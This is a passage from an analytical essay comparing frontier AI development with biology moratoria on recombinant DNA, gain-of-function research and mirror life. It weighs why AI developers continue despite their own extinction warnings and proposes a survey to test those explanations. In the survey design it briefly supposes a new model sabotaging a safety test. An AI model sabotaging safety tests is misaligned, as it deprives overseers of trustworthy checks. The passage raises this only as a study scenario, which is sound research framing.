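The latest restriction also came from the government. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways and could seriously damage society. Researchers must certify whether their projects qualify, and an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative certifications. Anyone who fails to recognize and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could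 turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use just one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognize most microbes by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses that prey on bacteria, so both might fail to stop it. If it escaped, it could infect people, animals and crops around the world.

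Two chemists warned about this in *Science* in 1992, but interest in making mirror organisms grew. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in February 2019 to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and that mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. That year the foundation gave several million dollars to researchers who proposed to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells." The researchers evidently saw safety as part of the project rather than a reason to avoid it.

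Ornes reports that the suggestion to look into the risks of building such cells came from someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky cofounded. In 2019, Open Philanthropy began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including mirror life. On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists called in *Science* for a halt to efforts to create mirror life and published a 299-page technical report. McCarty and Moorhouse note in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had once hoped to help create it, now argued against doing so. The signatories asked other scientists to look for mistakes. One signatory, Sebastian Oehm, told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that an error would have been great news for the world, but nobody had found one.

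These researchers gave up an ambitious goal that had attracted public money. They could keep working in their field, because mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs and chemists can produce many of them without a living mirror cell. Such a cell was also still 10 to 30 years away by most estimates.

The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington thinks that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary ones, and he doubts the value of raising an alarm so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The evidence on immunity is also incomplete. Mice injected with mirror proteins produce no detectable antibodies, but no one has a mirror bacterium to test. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady wants laboratories to check whether the immune system would miss such an organism, without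 making anything dangerous.

According to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism in July 2026. Several American funders have refused to pay for such work, and a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium. In February, Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet declared a moratorium. The US funding ban of July covers creating mirror organisms but exempts purely computational research.

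Scientists agree less about the steps that lead to a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome, which a mirror cell would need to make proteins, but others want one because it could simplify drug manufacturing. Scientists who sincerely renounce creating mirror life can therefore still bring it closer by building its parts. A United Nations advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing as laboratories made more of these parts.

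### How frontier AI compares

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1, 2012 | Mirror life, 2026 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do the work | Several, and more preparing | Two had done it | None yet | A small number of companies |
| Commercial stakes | No products yet | Small; mainly public health research | Possible drugs | The companies' main business |
| Safer substitutes | Weakened bacteria | Disputed | Mirror molecules without a cell | Narrower or weaker systems, which may sell less well |
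| Checking compliance | Mostly through one funder | Through government funders | Through funders and perhaps sellers of mirror DNA | Large data centres are visible, but not what runs in them |
| Distance from a finished product | Years | Viruses already made | 10 to 30 years | Already on sale, with stronger versions coming |

Some of the AI companies are in rival countries, and no single funder supports them all. These differences from biology explain more than the number of groups does. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, so their leaders could easily meet, whereas Berg's group had to persuade an entire profession. But a biologist who ignored the 1976 guidelines could lose an NIH grant, and no comparable body can cut off a frontier lab's funding.

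Compliance was also hard to check in the biologists' cases. Nobody inspected every laboratory in 1974, and the signatories stopped without proof that others would. They could risk trusting their colleagues because someone who cheated might publish first but would not put them out of business. A frontier lab that trusts the wrong rival could lose its customers and investors, so it has a better reason to demand proof.

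Commercial stakes are therefore the strongest explanation that does not involve denial. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledged that the new techniques had no practical uses yet, but predicted significant ones. Berg and his colleagues were putting off discoveries. An AI company that stopped would be putting off income, so its leaders could see the danger clearly and still think they could not afford to stop alone. The flu researchers had less at stake than an AI company, yet they defended their work and returned to it. In these three cases, biologists have indefinitely renounced only one thing, which nobody could yet build.

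It is harder to decide where to stop when dangerous work also yields useful products and has no good substitutes. Adamala could reject mirror cells and continue to work in synthetic biology. An engineer who rejects superintelligence has no such obvious boundary, because each new model is both a useful product and a step toward what they fear. Engineers can be honestly unsure where to stop, but this uncertainty also leaves room for denial, since people who would rather not stop can always say that the line is unclear.

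Berg's group was not sure which experiments were too dangerous either. They chose two types to postpone, urged caution about another, and expected to revise their judgment. AI developers could do something similar, for example by refusing to let a model train its successor until people can check the result. Anthropic takes a modest step in this direction by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for such research. "Pacing the Frontier," by contrast, asks for tools to slow AI down but does not name any experiment its signatories would postpone.

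Most of the signatories may not have been free to halt a dangerous experiment. Berg ran his own laboratory and could drop an experiment after a phone call, but an engineer who refuses a training run might lose the assignment to a colleague. The founders and chief scientists who signed have less of an excuse than junior staff because they help choose the experiments. But they also face the most commercial pressure, so their failure to name one is still weak evidence of denial. A better test would be a dangerous experiment with little commercial value, which a lab could give up almost as easily as biologists gave up mirror bacteria. Competition would be a poor excuse for leaders who ran such an experiment despite thinking it could be catastrophic.

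## Is it denial, or something else?

The biologists' example suggests that AI developers may keep going because they would lose a lot by stopping, which doesn't require anyone to be in denial. Some critics think developers don't believe their own warnings, and others think the warnings help to sell AI. To be useful here, the idea of socially organized denial should explain something about developers that these other explanations don't.

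### Perhaps developers do not believe it

A developer who thinks AI is safe isn't avoiding a disturbing fact. The AI researcher Gary Marcus considers cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) classes job losses and the concentration of power as observable risks and misaligned superintelligence as a speculative one.

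People can reach such views by serious reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence safe forever. Both men regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could already do, but they disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Engineers who share LeCun's forecasts can therefore build AI without feeling that they are doing wrong.

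Disbelief can't explain Hubinger or Marks unless they are lying, but it may explain many of their colleagues. The blogger Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, sees two groups in every AI company. Some people build superhuman AI because they fear what would happen without them, and others because there is nothing they would rather do. He expects the frightened group to leave eventually. If he is right, a lab could carry on without any denial, because the people troubled by the work would have gone.

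### Perhaps they are making a reasoned gamble

Developers who accept the replacement argument, as Coxon said his colleagues at Anthropic did, see their work as a risk worth taking. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats the combination of loud warnings and faster development as a failure of coordination. It compares this with the failure to reach the fifteen-hour working week that the economist John Maynard Keynes imagined. In both cases, anyone who slows down alone ends up worse off.

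Someone making a reasoned gamble should notice when the odds change, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI seems to have done so. He wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

The gamble also depends on accurate beliefs about rivals. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. A developer who had joined the race reluctantly would be glad to learn that a rival was less dangerous than it seemed, while one who wanted an excuse would be less curious or would quickly find another rival to worry about.

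### Perhaps they want money and status

Marks named commercial pressure as one reason companies continue, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. An older account of OpenAI also suggests commercial motives. In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy adviser, suggested that AI labs form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one participant's memory of an old dispute, but it suggests some leaders wanted to win before they had many rivals to fear.

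The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that money is the main motive. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes from a narrow kind of AI agent that has hacking tools and runs for days without supervision. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on their revenue. He suspects their leaders continue because they believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it, and they want to be the ones who build it.

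Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale as a plan to have AI improve AI, and writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If Anthropic is right about its business, Newport has underestimated how much a developer would lose by stopping. Either way, a developer who knowingly accepts the danger in return for wealth or a place in history is not in denial about it.

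### Perhaps the warnings are marketing

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette companies. In December 1953 American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead direct attention to harms that have not happened yet. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's language about extinction and praising voluntary rules that American companies had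 designed. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting. He thinks they probably saw that the story was working and kept telling it.

Other critics regard the warnings as advertising. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk about extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that stories like the one OpenAI published about GPT-4 are "the best advertising money can't buy," and criticizes the company for leaving out the prompts and human help behind the model's behaviour.

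Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks can be real and the warnings sincere, but thinks the warnings still help sell the product. Customers may assume that a machine capable of wiping out civilization can also handle everyday tasks such as email.

#### Warnings that cost money

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that AI leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. People without a stake in the companies are worried too. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. LeCun runs an AI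 company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, though he would presumably benefit from the publicity too.

Some people have also risked or given up money to warn others. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement even though he thought refusing could cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic shares, told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

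Warnings can hurt companies too. After Coxon resigned, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's share sale must wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." A company is unlikely to seek that kind of attention as marketing weeks before a share sale.

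Alexander goes too far in concluding that the marketing stories are "clearly false." His evidence refutes the claim that companies invented the fear, but people can use a fear they honestly hold to their advantage. The evidence also does not refute Kayser-Bril's point about attention, since politicians have limited time and even a sincere warning can distract them. Nor does it refute Quanta Magazine's criticism, because OpenAI's omission made GPT-4 sound more independent than it was, whatever the company intended.

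Advertising offers better evidence against the idea that fear is a good sales pitch. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include empowerment and efficiency. Companies seem to prefer such themes to catastrophe when they pay for the message. Anthropic's prospectus is harder to interpret. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentioned extinction only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

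The marketing explanation also covers only what companies say in public. Even if every executive exaggerated the danger to impress investors, that would not explain how an engineer at the same company could be privately frightened and still go to work.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Low estimates of the risk, even in anonymous answers | About half of surveyed AI authors gave at least 10%, but most are academics | Anonymous answers from lab staff |
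| Reasoned gamble | Clear conditions for stopping, and conduct that changes with rivals or evidence | OpenAI paused after incidents and Anthropic delayed training, but stated conditions are vague | What staff would do if rivals stopped |
| Money and status | Opinions that follow a person's shares and career prospects | Senior staff reportedly worry more, though they probably own more shares | Opinions and resignations compared with shareholdings |
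| Marketing | Stronger warnings in public than in private, which fade when they become costly | Coxon heard more fear in private, and the warnings continued despite political trouble | How companies plan their public statements |
| Socially organized denial | Open talk about risk but discomfort or punishment when someone draws practical conclusions, with different reactions in teams that know the same facts | Labs discuss extinction freely, and workers elsewhere learned which concerns were "out of scope" | Observation of ordinary planning meetings |

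The marketing explanation is the weakest, at least as an account of what developers believe. VandeHei and Allen had been talking to dozens of people inside OpenAI and Anthropic for months and found them increasingly "spooked," which also suggests the fear is more than a public performance. Critics told VandeHei and Allen that the companies wanted rules that would favour the largest firms. Some rules might do that, but this doesn't explain why people who have left the industry, or never worked in it, express the same fears.

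The evidence that money is the motive is mixed. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Nolan reports that President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its technology. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in. But this dispute was about how customers use the models, so it does not show that Anthropic would give up as much to avoid building a more dangerous model. Mowshowitz reads the company's October prospectus to mean that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The following month, Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks without waiting for other companies, so it acted slightly more cautiously than its prospectus suggested. This fits a reasoned gamble better than simple greed, although the delay was short.

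The letter about pacing AI, *Pacing the Frontier*, offers one new clue about socially organized denial. A copy of its signatures from the day it appeared lists 867 named and 267 anonymous employees. Nearly a quarter hid their names from the public, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter's request. They may have feared their managers or colleagues, which would fit the denial account. They may also have worried about future employers or strangers on the internet, or just disliked publicity.

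The second half of the prediction, about teams that know the same facts, has barely been tested. Coxon thought people at Anthropic took the stakes more seriously than people at OpenAI, and Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign the letter. But the two companies attract different people, so the gap could reflect who joined rather than what they learned from one another.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. An engineer might join a lab after reasoning that the risk is worth taking, come to enjoy the money, and then avoid finding out whether the risk is still worth taking. Her reaction to bad news might show whether she is in denial now, which her original reasons for joining would not.

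### Could anyone disprove denial?

If every possible behaviour counts as a sign of denial, no behaviour is evidence of it. An observer determined to find denial can interpret engineers' silence about extinction as avoidance, their jokes about it as a way to relieve tension, and their signing of a letter as a way to put off a decision. Each of these interpretations may be right in a particular case.

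An engineer can also be accused of denial whether they think AI is harmless or think it might kill everyone. Field cites a 2021 paper by Yampolskiy called *AI Risk Denialism*, where "denialism" refers to doubting the risk. Neither accusation helps anyone work out how dangerous AI is. Koçak and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing what speakers argue without making claims about why they argue it.

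Critics who use the word "denial" may also assume that the danger is real and that stopping is the right response. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames but that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He thinks AI companies that believe their own warnings must stop immediately and do all they can to stop the others. If they don't believe the warnings, he writes, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

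The comparison assumes that a careful AI lab would make people safer by stopping, as Ford would by no longer selling trucks that catch fire. Drivers would clearly be safer if Ford stopped, even if other companies kept selling such trucks, but the effect of an AI lab stopping depends on what its rivals do next. Carlsmith believes his own warnings but doesn't accept that he must leave Anthropic. He may have misjudged the effects of working there, but that would be a mistake about strategy rather than denial.

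A person could be in implicatory denial even about an imaginary danger, as long as they believed in it. But an observer needs some standard for how the person ought to respond, and the fairest one is the person's own. Suppose an engineer says that anyone who puts the risk above 10% should leave capabilities research. He puts it at 15%, stays in his job, and changes the subject when someone asks why. Even an observer who thinks AI is safe could see that he isn't following his own rule.

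### Users, investors, governments and critics

If developers can be in denial, so can anyone else who believes the danger is real. A person who thinks AI may well kill everyone and still pays for a chatbot every month is much like a driver in Bygdaby. Cancelling one subscription would hardly affect the race, but Marcus has called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, which a worried user could at least join.

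Investors in Anthropic can't claim they weren't warned. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of the company's prospectus runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. In it, Anthropic admitted that its models might improve faster than its ability to make them safe, and warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A prospectus encourages a kind of interpretive denial, because it lists human extinction among the things that could hurt the business, next to expensive computing contracts. Yet investors can't protect themselves against extinction by owning other shares, as they can against a bankruptcy. Small shareholders will still have little say in what Anthropic does, since its founders will keep most of the control. The investors who had already given it $141 billion were in a better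 position to ask for conditions.

Governments have the most power to act, so they have the weakest claim to be helpless. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop" and said that markets, cooperation between companies and work with government could reduce the harms. He seems simply to disagree about the danger. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell." He can write and vote on laws, so his actions are a fair measure of how seriously he takes it. Senator Bernie Sanders, also alarmed, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

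Critics who think extinction is a fantasy are not in implicatory denial, because they reject the danger itself. It is less clear whether the term applies to critics who grant that the danger may be real and then discuss only the motives of the people warning about it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about extinction work as "wishful worries," imagined threats that draw attention away from urgent problems. Talk about hype could draw attention away from extinction in the same way. But that would be an unfair criticism of Serazio, who studies media and was entitled to write only about advertising.

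### A study that could decide

A research team could test these explanations with a survey, a few experiments and a year of follow-up. The team would need to recruit about 1,200 technical employees from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, chosen at random within each company and paid for their time. It could usefully compare safety and capabilities staff at these labs, AI engineers at companies that do not train frontier models, and people who recently left a lab. A university should run the study and contact people at their personal addresses, so that employers could not tell who took part.

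#### Asking questions that people fear to answer

Anonymity may not be enough protection for the most sensitive question, which is whether respondents think their own team should stop its current work. A list experiment would protect them further. Half of the lab employees would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agreed with. The other half would see the same four, plus "My team should stop its current work." If the first group agreed with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the difference of 0.3 would mean that about 30% of employees agree with the extra statement, but nobody would know which ones. With 600 people in each half, the margin of error would be roughly 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a rare opinion from a common one.

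The team would also ask each person to estimate the risk, using a fixed definition and date, and to say what level of risk should make someone in their job quit. Half of the respondents would answer the question about quitting first. If those who estimated the risk first gave a higher threshold for quitting, they might be adjusting their standards to excuse themselves. But giving one number can influence the next for more ordinary reasons, so the comparison groups should answer the same questions about lab employees. A larger effect among the employees would suggest that they were protecting themselves.

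#### Changing the circumstances

Next, each employee would read a short scenario in which their lab considers a two-year halt, and say whether they would support it. The researchers would vary the details at random. In some versions rivals have verifiably stopped, in some a new model has sabotaged a safety test, and in some the company guarantees everyone's salary and shares. People making a reasoned gamble should respond strongly to the first two changes, while people who stay for the money should respond most to the guarantee. Those who do not believe in the danger should see little reason to halt in any version. People may not act as they say they would in an imagined situation, so the team should also check whether employees resign or voice doubts more often just after their shares vest.

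To test for avoidance, the researchers could offer respondents a choice of two short reports, one on safety problems in the kind of model their team builds and one on similar problems at a rival. People who think the danger is imaginary should have little interest in either report, while those making a reasoned gamble should want both. If denial is socially organized, people who rate the risk as high should still tend to avoid the report about their own work, especially in teams where colleagues discourage such questions. The researchers would first have to ask what respondents already knew, since some would skip a report they had written themselves.

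#### Watching teams at work

The most important evidence would come from meetings. For four weeks, members of perhaps 30 teams would keep a short private diary of whether anyone had questioned a project because of catastrophic risk, and how the others reacted. They would also guess what their colleagues thought, which would show whether they were misreading one another's silence. Teams working on the same model have much the same information, so if some talked easily about stopping and others punished such talk with awkward silence, and their members had held similar views when they joined, the teams' norms would be the likely reason. A year later, the researchers could see who had changed projects, objected to a training run or left.

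Before collecting data, the team should publish a list of the results that would count against denial. For example, employees might raise the question of stopping as easily as any other technical question, choose the report about their own models, and change their minds when rivals stop. If most employees did all three, the denial explanation would have failed at those labs.

The companies might refuse to cooperate, and after the dismissals at OpenAI many employees would hesitate to talk to outsiders. The survey could go ahead without the companies' permission, but the diaries would be difficult because staff could not safely describe confidential meetings. A cheaper start would be to contact the 867 people who signed the July letter on its first day and ask what they have done differently at work since.
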